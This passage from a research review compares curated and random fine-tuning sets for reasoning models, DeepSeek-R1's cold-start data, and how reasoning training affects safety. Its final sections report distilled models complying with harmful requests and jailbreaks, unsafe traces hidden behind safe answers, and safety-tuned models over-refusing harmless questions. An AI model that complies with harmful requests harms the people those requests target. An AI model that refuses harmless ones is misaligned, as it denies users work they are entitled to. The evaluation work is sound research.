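Both models attempted the same problems, though, and the s1 team's interval for the gap (3.3 to 26.7 points) takes this into account. Resampling gives that interval if the model trained on s1K solved the same 11 problems as the other model and four more, so the AIME comparison depends on four problems. If neither training set were better, and either model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those problems, the same model would solve all four one time in eight.

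Resampling the test questions also cannot show what would have happened if the team had trained the models again or drawn a different random set of 1,000 examples.

### The same model, tested again and trained again

Reasoning models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its predicted probability. A number called the random seed fixes those choices, so the same model gets different scores with different seeds. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Their table of retested models shows smaller spreads on AIME 2024, mostly 3 to 6 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME 2024.

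Scores also depended on the computing cluster and the evaluation program. One model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five clusters. A 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

A model's benchmark score can vary by several points even when averaged over repeated attempts. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 42.9%, 43.8% and 47.5% for Qwen3-1.7B on the same AIME 2024 problems, each averaged over eight attempts per problem. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also warns that two separate sets of five runs can give different impressions of a model's performance.

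Training adds more randomness. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the parameters that fine-tuning adds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The test had 1,000 questions and the team always took the model's most probable token, so neither a small test nor random sampling of answers can explain the spread.

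The standard deviation of those scores is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use it to work out how many times a team would have to train on each set to detect a gap of Δ points:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

σ is the standard deviation between training runs. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of finding a gap when none exists and a 90% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a 6.3-point gap takes about 11 runs per set, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 100. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ. It could plausibly be as low as 2.3 points, but even then detecting a 2-point gap would take about 28 runs per set, and most comparisons of chosen and random sets use only one.

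### A random thousand beside s1K and LIMO

Li, Emad and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran the largest set of these comparisons in *NaturalThoughts*. They had R1 answer questions from NaturalReasoning, a collection of 2.8 million questions in many subjects. They then trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a random thousand examples from this pool, on s1K, and on LIMO's first set. R1 was the teacher for all three.

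| Training set | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO (817) | 34.0 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 23.9 |
| s1K (1,000) | 36.9 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 27.2 |
| Random (1,000) | 37.1 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 27.3 |

(MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are large multiple-choice tests across many subjects, with 12,032 and 26,529 questions.)

The 1,000 random examples beat LIMO on every test and roughly tied with s1K. The comparison isn't a proper random control, because the sets came from different pools. The Meta pool and three of the tests cover many subjects. LIMO is entirely mathematics, and s1K is mostly mathematics. On MATH500, a mathematics test, s1K scored 1.6 points higher than the random set. But LIMO scored lower than the random set even on that test, which is hard to reconcile with careful selection being decisive.

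The team also ran proper controls, with larger sets from its own pool. Three selection rules did best at 10,000 examples. One favoured long traces, and another kept questions that R1 and a model without long reasoning answered differently, treating the disagreement as a sign of difficulty. The third used a model to label the strategies in each trace, such as backtracking or self-checking, and favoured traces with a moderately large number of different strategies. The table gives the average over the four tests.

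| Student | Selection | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 46.4 | 50.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Long traces | 47.5 | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Models disagree | 47.6 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Varied strategies | 47.3 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 52.9 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Long traces | 53.5 | 55.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Models disagree | 53.3 | 55.3 | – |
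| Qwen2.5-7B | Varied strategies | 53.6 | 54.9 | 57.4 |

The chosen sets beat the random ones in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by about a point with Llama and half a point with Qwen. Increasing the random set from 10,000 to 100,000 examples raised Llama's score by nearly four points. Trace length doesn't explain all of the gains, because the set with varied strategies had almost the same spread of lengths as the random set and still did better.

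The 15 wins are weaker evidence than they look. The comparisons share six random sets, so one unlucky draw would make up to three rules look better than they are. The team reports a margin of error of less than a point for each GPQA and MATH500 score, but this only accounts for variation between repeated tests of one trained model, not between training runs. For Llama, keeping questions on which the two models disagreed was the best rule at 100,000 examples but the worst at 500,000, where it scored 1.8 points below the random set.

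Some rules did harm. Taking equal numbers of questions from every topic gave an average of 42.4, four points below random.

### A prediction that failed

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran a cleaner test of selection by style. Their pool held 62,562 demonstrations, nearly all with model-written traces in Greek. They had discarded generated traces with wrong final answers, and they then scored each trace for signs of real reasoning. Phrases that mark backtracking got 40% of the weight, phrases that mark checking got 25%, flowing prose rather than numbered lists got 25%, and length got 10%. This scoring is close to LIMO's word-count formula.

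Before training, the researchers predicted that the top 15,607 traces would beat a random 15,607 by more than 2 points. The chosen set scored 69.5%, the random set 69.0% and the full pool 69.5%. (The paper's caption gives the half-point gap a minus sign, but the scores favour the chosen set.) The two sets did differ in style, with average scores of 0.84 and 0.59 out of 1.

The researchers had expected selection to help, partly because their smaller sets had seemed to do better in earlier experiments. But those sets had come from different versions of the data, and the pattern disappeared once they drew the chosen and random sets from the same pool.

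The paper's heading for this result, that data selection does nothing, is too strong. Each set had one training run, and by the paper's formula, detecting a 2-point gain would have taken about a hundred. Selection may also have had little to improve, because fine-tuning changed the language in which the models reasoned but did not raise their accuracy. The best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5%, against 77.2% for the starting model. The experiment does provide evidence against a large benefit from choosing traces that sound thoughtful, as does Du's experiment with phrases like "but wait".

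### Where selection did help

The strongest positive result comes from the DCVLR challenge at NeurIPS 2025. The organizers fixed the model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct), the training recipe and the tests, and entrants supplied only the training data. The questions involved images as well as text.

In *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols*, Shin, Buriek and colleagues (2026) entered a set of 1,000 examples in a competition, then tested which of their choices had mattered. They gave the model 16 attempts at each question in one of the organizers' datasets and built sets of 1,000 based on how often it answered correctly.

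| Chosen examples | Score (%) | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in at most 3 of 16 attempts | 47.2 | 2.3 |
| Solved in at most 8 of 16 attempts | 49.1 | 0.2 |
| Solved in at least 15 of 16 attempts | 44.0 | 2.4 |
| Random | 47.5 | 1.0 |

The team trained on random sets five times and on each of the other sets three times. The 1.6-point gain from the moderate threshold is more than three times its standard error, so it is the best-supported gain from selection in this section. It is slightly inflated, because the team compared three thresholds on the same tests and this one was singled out afterward.

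Keeping only the hardest questions was no better than drawing at random. Methods meant to increase variety, such as balancing clusters of similar examples, did not beat the difficulty filter, and combining them with the filter brought no further gain.

About two-thirds of the 1.6 points came from OlympiadBench, where the untrained model scored 13.4%. Training on random examples lowered this to 11.2%, while training on the moderately hard ones raised it to 14.4%, so much of selection's advantage on this benchmark came from avoiding a decline.

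The choice of dataset mattered far more than the difficulty filter. The untrained model averaged 38.4% over all the tests. Training on a random thousand examples from the right dataset added 9.1 points, and the filter added another 1.6. The team's original competition entry scored 46.0%, below the 47.5% average for random draws from the dataset that supplied most of its examples.

At the other end of the scale, 512,000 chosen examples beat a random draw by 1.5 points in Instella-MoE's final round of fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues drew both sets from the same pool and trained the same partly fine-tuned model on each. For the chosen set, a judge model diagnosed the student's mistakes on a separate set of questions, a larger model turned the diagnoses into search queries, and a program retrieved matching examples.

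Scores rose on nine of the eleven tests, but unevenly. The score on AIME 2025 rose by 3.6 points, about one problem, while the score on AIME 2024 fell by half a point. The largest gain, 4.8 points, was in following instructions, which is odd because the procedure targeted only mathematics and code and filled the rest of the set at random. Better mathematics and code examples may have helped indirectly, but a difference that size could also be due to chance, and the team reports no repeated runs.

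### Why a random draw is hard to beat

A random draw has the advantage of resembling the pool it comes from. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five ways of scoring an example's difficulty on three multiple-choice datasets, with Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B as students. Random draws were consistently competitive and often did best.

To find out why, they grouped each dataset into clusters of similar examples and compared each cluster's share of the chosen set with its share of the full dataset. The random sets always matched the full dataset most closely, while the sets chosen by difficulty score concentrated on a narrower range of examples. Models trained on sets that matched less closely tended to be less accurate, with correlations between mismatch and accuracy of −0.71 to −0.90. Set size may explain some of this, since larger sets tend to match better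 and also train better models.

This could explain why spreading examples evenly over topics did worse than random selection in both *s1* and *NaturalThoughts*. An even spread takes as many examples from a rare topic as from a common one, so the resulting set looks less like the pool. The explanation also fits the DCVLR result, where a loose difficulty threshold helped and a strict one didn't. The loose threshold removed the easiest questions but still left a broad mix.

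Pandia and colleagues trained their models on short answers, though, so the explanation is only a reasonable guess for long reasoning. A representative sample is also only as good as the pool it comes from. Tülu 3 is a large mixture of many kinds of task, and a random draw from it no longer guaranteed a balanced set. At small sizes, picking one example from each cluster worked better than drawing at random.

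### Different students need different examples

Studies may disagree partly because they look for one best set, when the best set depends on the model being trained. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best single selection rule changed with the task and the model, even among models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied this directly in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*. Two teacher models answered about 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers calculated the probability that the student model assigned to each answer before training. They built one set from the most probable answers, which were close to what the student might have written, and another from the least probable. The table gives the advantage of the most probable answers over the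 least probable, averaged over ten tests.

| Student | After one pass (points) | After five passes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +8.5 | +7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +10.9 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.0 | −1.5 |

After one training pass, every student did better with familiar answers. After five, this advantage was smaller for larger students, and the two largest did slightly better with unfamiliar answers. The smallest student, when trained on unfamiliar answers, tended to repeat the question or get stuck in a loop.

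Dang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which teacher and student are linear classifiers. With enough training, the student's parameters settle at

$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P_X\,(w_* - w_0)$$

w₀ is where the student starts, w* is the teacher, and P_X keeps only the part of the difference between them that the training examples reveal. If the teacher differs from the student in two respects and the examples involve only one, the student learns only that one. For a small student, P_X keeps even less, because it also drops whatever the student can't represent. Unfamiliar examples reveal more of the difference, but a student can't learn the parts it can't represent.

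The reversal for large students is less certain than the pattern for small ones. A gap of 1 or 1.5 points is small when each score is the best of 20 checkpoints saved during training. The larger students also came from different model families, including one built for mathematics, so the reversal may not be due to size alone. The main comparison had no random set, so it can't show whether either rule beats a random draw. The teachers were Qwen2.5-72B and a Gemma model, and all the students were Qwen models, so the Qwen teacher's answers were probably closer to the students' own output. If so, applying the rule partly meant choosing a teacher.

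Other results also suggest that the student model matters, but they don't settle how. Shin and colleagues trained three other models on the questions that were moderately hard for Qwen. Compared with training on random sets, this raised Molmo-7B's score by 5.1 points and Phi-4's by 1.3, but lowered Gemma3-4B's by 0.9. Dang and colleagues' account implies that LIMO's very hard problems should suit large students best. Huang and Guo found the reverse. Relative to a random set, LIMO did better with small students than with large ones, although the two sets came from different pools.

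### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the comparisons in which the chosen and random sets came from the same pool, including the question filters that Guha and colleagues tested for OpenThoughts. For *NaturalThoughts*, it gives the best selection rule at each set size. Newer work on automatic selection, such as *AIR* (2025) and *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026), also uses random draws as a baseline.

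| Study | Student | Examples | Gain over random (points) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 13.3 (AIME 2024) | 95% interval 3.3 to 26.7, for test questions only |
| Shin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 1,000 | 1.6 | Standard error about 0.5, from 3 and 5 runs |
| Li and colleagues (*NaturalThoughts*) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10,000; 100,000; 500,000 | 1.2; 1.6; 1.4 | No repeated training reported |
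| Li and colleagues (*NaturalThoughts*) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10,000; 100,000; 500,000 | 0.7; 0.6; 0.1 | No repeated training reported |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15,607 | 0.5 | One run each; seeds alone moved scores by 7.7 |
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31,600 | About 4 (mathematics), 6 (code) | Standard error about 0.5 per score |
| Liu and colleagues | Instella-MoE | 512,000 | 1.5 | No repeated training reported |

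The one double-digit gain comes from the smallest test. On larger tests, chosen sets usually scored zero to two points higher than random ones, whether they held a thousand examples or half a million. Guha's results are the exception, and their small standard errors make them harder to dismiss, but they somewhat overstate the gain because they show the best of several filters for each subject. Nearly all the differences in the table favor the chosen set because most rows show a winning selection rule. The losing rules in *NaturalThoughts* scored as much as four points below random.

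The selection rules that beat a random draw mostly picked harder questions or longer traces, while scoring traces by how thoughtful they sounded made no measurable difference. Selection therefore probably helps, but in most of these studies it helped much less than changing the source or teacher. A gain of a point or two is worth having if a program can make the selection, but it would seldom justify paying people to read thousands of traces.

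## Cold-start data: people set what an answer check leaves open

Careful selection usually adds a point or two on tests of answer accuracy, which is also what the reward in reinforcement learning measures. But a company releasing a model also cares whether users can follow its reasoning, whether it stays in their language, what tone it takes and whether it refuses to help with a crime. People who defend using examples shaped by humans can therefore concede that selection does little for accuracy. They argue that a small set of demonstrations still decides these other qualities, because checking the final answer doesn't push them in any direction.

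The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained it mainly with reinforcement learning, but first fine-tuned the base model on cold-start data, a small set of demonstrations that people helped edit. The company also trained a related model, R1-Zero, without any demonstrations, so comparing the two models can show what the editing changed.

### Reinforcement learning without examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team trained R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. They prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and deliberately didn't ask for reflection or any particular way of solving problems. A program rewarded correct answers and correctly placed tags.

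The model still developed long reasoning. According to the team's first report, published in January 2025, its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

The traces were hard to read, though, and often switched between languages. The training method explains why nothing corrected this. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

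$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the cookie problem and all four reach six, but one switches from English to Chinese halfway through. All four earn the same reward, so none differs from the average and the training step favours none of them. If the mixed-language attempt were the only correct one, training would make it more likely.

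### How DeepSeek made the cold start

The team began with several thousand varied reasoning problems. R1-Zero generated multiple traces for each at a temperature of 1.0, a fairly high setting that makes a model's word choice more varied. Programs then discarded traces with wrong answers, heavy repetition or mixed languages.

Next came the human part. Annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style. The team wanted each trace to start by making sense of the problem, then reason in detail, reflect and check, all in the first person. For the cookie problem, an annotator might have turned "4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 96, so 6 each" into "I need to find how many cookies each person gets. Four batches of two dozen makes eight dozen, which is 96. Let me check that before I divide." (Both versions are invented.)

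The team put these rewrites into a prompt as examples and had a language model rewrite more traces the same way. People then checked all the model's rewrites for quality and consistency. The paper doesn't give the number of traces that people rewrote themselves.

DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, did much of the cleanup. It translated traces into the language of the question and added a readable solution after each one, because R1-Zero had given only a final answer. Its instructions were to stay faithful to the trace and add no new steps. It also wrote short traces for trivial sums such as 1 + 1, so the model being trained wouldn't learn to reason at length about every question.

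R1-Zero had already found the solutions and a program had checked the answers, so people contributed only a style and a final check.

DeepSeek's team says this set has "thousands" of examples, while Lambert puts the figure at more than 100,000 in the September 2026 edition of his book. He may be counting several traces per problem, but he doesn't explain the difference. The smaller figure comes from the people who built the set, and it fits better with a human checking every rewrite. At two minutes each, checking 5,000 traces would take about 170 hours, and checking 100,000 would take more than 3,300.

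### Two accounts of why

In January 2025, the team said it used the cold start for readability and because designing the pattern of the data "with human priors" had produced better performance than R1-Zero's.

The later version of the paper describes the motive as "primarily product-driven", on the grounds that users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning reads like a person's own thoughts. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I".

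The later version also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It stresses that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering choices and isn't a sign of human-like intelligence. Although the team commissioned the rewriting, it adds that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond what human assumptions about good reasoning allow. The scores for each stage of training suggest that the second account is more accurate.

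### What the cold start cost and gained

The team tested three intermediate versions of R1, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. IFEval measures how reliably a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 95.9 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on the cold-start data | 59.0 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
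| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 95.9 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 95.4 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning on all kinds of request | 79.8 | 97.3 | 83.3 |

Fine-tuning on the cold-start set greatly raised the base model's AIME score, which was 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training. The resulting model, Dev1, scored 19 points below R1-Zero, which came from the same base model. But Dev1 had no reinforcement learning, so this gap doesn't show that the cold start lowered the score.

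Dev2 and R1-Zero are a fairer comparison, because both were trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and only Dev2 had the cold start. Dev2 scored 3.9 points lower on AIME, or about one problem, and the same on MATH500. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scored 25.4 points higher. The cold start therefore made the model much better at following instructions but did not measurably improve its mathematics.

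Two other differences complicate the comparison. Dev2's reinforcement learning included an extra reward for staying in one language, and it was probably shorter than R1-Zero's. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips and R1 for about 80 hours on the same chips. The cold start may have saved time by giving Dev2 a better starting point, but the cold-start traces came from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had to train first.

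The January claim of better performance rested on a gap of 8.8 points between R1 and R1-Zero on AIME. The later version raises R1-Zero's score from 71.0% to 77.9%, which leaves a gap of 1.9 points, less than one problem. R1 also went through two further stages of training, so even that gap can't be attributed to the cold start.

The IFEval score barely changed between Dev1 and Dev2, from 71.7% to 72.0%, so large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems had little effect on how well the model followed instructions. This is good evidence that a small set of demonstrations can shape behavior that the answer check doesn't test.

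The style then spread well beyond the original few thousand traces. DeepSeek used the model from the first round of reinforcement learning to write about 600,000 reasoning traces, kept only correct ones, and removed any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The team added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. For the final model, they fine-tuned the base model afresh on the combined set instead of continuing to train Dev2, so anything R1 inherited from the human rewrites came through this larger set.

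For the general examples, the team asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, and traces that begin by working out who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't stated. Annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy.

The results don't show that people had to do the rewriting. DeepSeek doesn't report a version in which a model rewrote the traces from written instructions, without human examples to copy. Cold-start data made that way might have raised the IFEval score just as much.

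### A separate reward for language

Demonstrations in a single language did not keep the model in a single language. When mixing reappeared during reinforcement learning, the team added a second reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

If the mixed one of the four correct attempts at the cookie problem is half in Chinese, the rewards become 2, 2, 2 and 1.5. The three English attempts each get an A of about 0.58 and the mixed one gets about −1.73, so training makes mixing less likely. Accuracy still comes first, because a correct attempt that is half in Chinese earns 1.5 and a wrong one entirely in English earns 1.

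DeepSeek tested this reward on the 7-billion-parameter model it had distilled from R1. According to the paper, that model had learned from the same cold-start data. Its traces stayed in one language throughout training with the reward, but mixed languages more and more without it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way. Coding scores were slightly lower with the reward, which the team accepted because people prefer traces they can read.

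This result limits the case for cold-start data. The model did not keep to the language of the demonstrations, perhaps because mixing languages slightly improves accuracy. A developer who wants to preserve a quality like consistent language may have to reward it throughout training, which turns a human preference into a rule that a program applies. People still chose to accept a slightly lower score for readability, but they didn't need to edit any traces to enforce that choice.

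### How later models start

Alibaba's Qwen team also began with a cold start, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) recommends using as few examples and training steps as possible. The team says this phase should teach basic patterns of reasoning without aiming for high scores straight away, which leaves more room for reinforcement learning to improve the model. The report doesn't give the size of the example set. After the cold start, the largest Qwen3 model rose from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024 in 170 steps of reinforcement learning.

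The Qwen team used models for most of the work. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct removed questions that were hard to check or that it could answer without a reasoning trace. It also labelled each question's subject so that the team could balance subjects across the set. QwQ-32B then wrote several solutions to each remaining question. People stepped in only to judge whether its answers were right on questions it kept failing.

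The team cared about more than correctness when it filtered the remaining solutions. It removed those with wrong answers or suspicious similarity to the validation questions. It also removed those that repeated themselves, guessed, contradicted their own summary, or changed language or style. A reward based on the final answer would not penalize these other faults if the answer was right.

Some developers use a large cold-start set. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a cold start of 120 billion tokens of reasoning traces in mathematics, science and code, about 28 times as many tokens as in R1's set of 800,000 examples. Afterwards the model could reason, scoring 59.6% on pooled AIME problems, but it scored only 32.8% on IFEval and 12.4% on a test of tool use. A second round of fine-tuning added conversation, instructions and tool calls. It raised those two scores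 to 71.1% and 58.6%, while the AIME score barely changed, at 60.0%. Evidently, reasoning traces alone don't teach a model to be a good assistant, even in large quantities, because the examples have to contain the behaviour the developer wants.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is still common among the largest models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. Each expert is fine-tuned on data from its field and then trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek combines the experts through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the experts would give each token. Lambert describes similar recipes at Xiaomi and Nvidia, where general fine-tuning comes before the experts' own training, but adds that methods still vary widely.

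Smaller research projects give a better idea of when a cold start is necessary, because some use it for one model but not another. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a cold start to teach it the formats for calling tools. The researchers had a larger Qwen model attempt 1,000 software and research tasks and kept the attempts that passed an automatic check. The cold start raised Qwen3-8B's score from 8.6% to 11.2% on a test of fixing software bugs, and from 12.7% to 16.4% on a search test. The newer Qwen3.5-9B went straight to the next stage without a cold start.

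*R3S* (2026), a study of reasoning in several languages, reports the same kind of choice. It gave a cold start to an R1-distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote poorly in the target languages, and skipped it for two small Qwen3 models. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) also started from Qwen3, and describes its light cold start as restoring a format the model already knew.

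These projects skipped or shortened the cold start because someone else had already done one. Alibaba made its smaller Qwen3 models by distilling the larger ones, whose cold start included filters and human checks. A researcher who begins with such a model inherits those decisions. R1-Zero, which started from a base model, is much stronger evidence that a developer can skip demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning may fail to produce a behaviour that the model lacks. *ImagineAgent* (2026), which describes a system that uses tools to interpret images, first tried to copy R1-Zero's approach. The model called its tools less and less often as training went on, so the researchers fine-tuned it before reinforcement learning instead. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) used 2,000 cold-start examples to teach a habit. The researchers chose the habit and told a larger model to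 demonstrate it by bringing in one misleading piece of evidence while answering, then dropping it on finding that it didn't support the argument.

A poor cold start can do lasting harm. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and video, on an existing set of reasoning traces. The model's scores on three video tests fell from 66.0% to 60.1%, from 67.1% to 64.0% and from 54.7% to 53.8%. Reinforcement learning did not repair the damage, and the final model was significantly worse than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. The paper attributes this to low-quality traces and leaves out the cold start. The result supports the Qwen team's advice.

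### What reasoning training did to refusals

Safety is the riskiest quality to leave to an answer check. A model trained on mathematics traces learns to keep working on any request until it has an answer, which could weaken its earlier training to refuse harmful ones.

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models on 310 harmful requests from the StrongReject set and on 250 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying. The responses were graded by Llama-Guard, a safety classifier that had agreed with human labels 88.2% of the time in a pilot test. No model did well on both sets. R1 responded safely to 84.7% of the harmful requests and 62.8% of the jailbreaks, compared with 19.2% and 48.8% for its smallest distilled version, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

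Those low scores don't prove that training on reasoning traces made the models less safe, because DeepSeek built most of its distilled models on base or mathematics models, which probably refused few requests to begin with. The exception is the 70-billion-parameter version, which started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model Meta had already trained for safety. Jiang and colleagues compared the two on 350 prompts for which the classifier had flagged a response. GPT-4o judged Llama's response safer in 45.7% of the pairs and the distilled model's safer in 32.3%. Fine-tuning on R1's traces therefore weakened Llama's refusals but did not erase them.

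Comparing results from two papers suggests a larger drop. Sky-T1, another reasoning model in Jiang's test, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as s1 and LIMO did, and gave safe responses to 51.4% of the harmful requests. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.4% for that starting model on almost the same requests with the same classifier. The two teams' scores for other models differ by up to 26 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but 48 points is too large to dismiss. QwQ-32B-Preview, which had the same starting model, scored 97.1%. A model can evidently learn long reasoning and still refuse harmful requests if the developer trains for both.

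Jiang and colleagues also graded the traces and the final answers separately. On the harmful requests, 22.4% of responses from the R1 family had a safe answer after an unsafe trace, so a check on the answer alone would have missed the unsafe traces. Forcing the models to answer without a trace made them safer. This suggests that they could still recognise a harmful request, but that reasoning at length made them less likely to refuse it.

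### Restoring refusals with a thousand examples

If a model still has the ability to refuse, a small set of demonstrations might be enough to make it refuse again. Wang and colleagues tested this with STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples modelled on s1 and LIMO.

They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources, some written by people and others by models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. They sorted the requests into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, and wrote a policy for each, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They then gave R1 each request with the relevant policy, and R1 wrote a trace applying the policy before it responded.

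GPT-4o scored every example out of 10 for safety, for applying only the relevant rules and for sound reasoning. The team kept the 2,368 examples with full marks on all three. To reduce these to 1,000 without losing variety, they gave each example x a score for how common its kind was:

$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = p_s(x) \cdot p_c(x)$$

Here p_s is the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source, and p_c is the share in the same category. If either share was below average, the score was zero. An example whose source supplied 20% of the set and whose category made up 25% would score 0.05. A program repeatedly removed the example with the highest score.

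Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five of DeepSeek's distilled models on the result. They trained each model for five passes in batches of 128, which is only about 40 updates. The table shows average scores on four safety tests and five reasoning tests.

| Parameters | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
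| 7 billion | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| 8 billion | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| 14 billion | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| 32 billion | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

On average, safety rose 40 points and reasoning fell about one point. No selection effect on mathematics is nearly as large as this safety gain. But the comparison with other training sets shows that much of the gain comes from showing the models any suitable refusals at all.

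| Training set | Safety, 1.5 billion | Safety, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 45.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with lower scores | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 90.3 | 93.3 |

Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain, a set of 40,000 safety examples with long traces but no explicit policies. Training on a random thousand closed about half the gap between the untreated models and 90%. The other 39,000 added only 3.5 to 5.2 points, which demonstrates "less is more" better than anything in *s1* or *LIMO*.

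STAR-1's thousand lower-scoring examples did better still, by 10 and 17 points. The policies probably explain much of this gain, although the two pools also contain different requests. The thousand top-scoring examples added another 14 and 9 points. This suggests that GPT-4o gave higher scores to better examples, but the comparison, like LIMO's test of five quality levels, includes no random sample from the same pool.

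When the team removed the traces and trained reasoning models on the responses alone, safety fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for the smallest model, from 93.3% to 79.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 94.6% to 89.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Three ordinary chat models did slightly better without the traces. Demonstrations seem to work best when they have the same form as the trained model's usual output.

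The safety scores also make the method look better than it is, because all four tests consist of harmful prompts and a model can score well by refusing too much. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, two models trained on STAR-1 responded properly to only 68.9% of the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless variants of STAR-1's requests and added 915 of them to the training set. The rate rose to 78.1%, while safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Someone has to decide whether that gain is worth the loss in safety, because the answer can't be determined from either score.

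In STAR-1, people defined the eight categories, wrote the policies and required full marks. Models wrote the traces and scored them. As with R1's language reward, people set the standard, and the team didn't need them to pick the examples that met it.

### Safety after further reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues measured safety immediately after fine-tuning, but many developers would then train such a model with reinforcement learning. R1's history offers mixed evidence about whether the safety behavior would last. R1's gains in following instructions lasted through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, but the distilled model's habit of staying in one language did not last without a separate reward. Refusals might or might not last, since a reward for correct mathematics doesn't depend on them.

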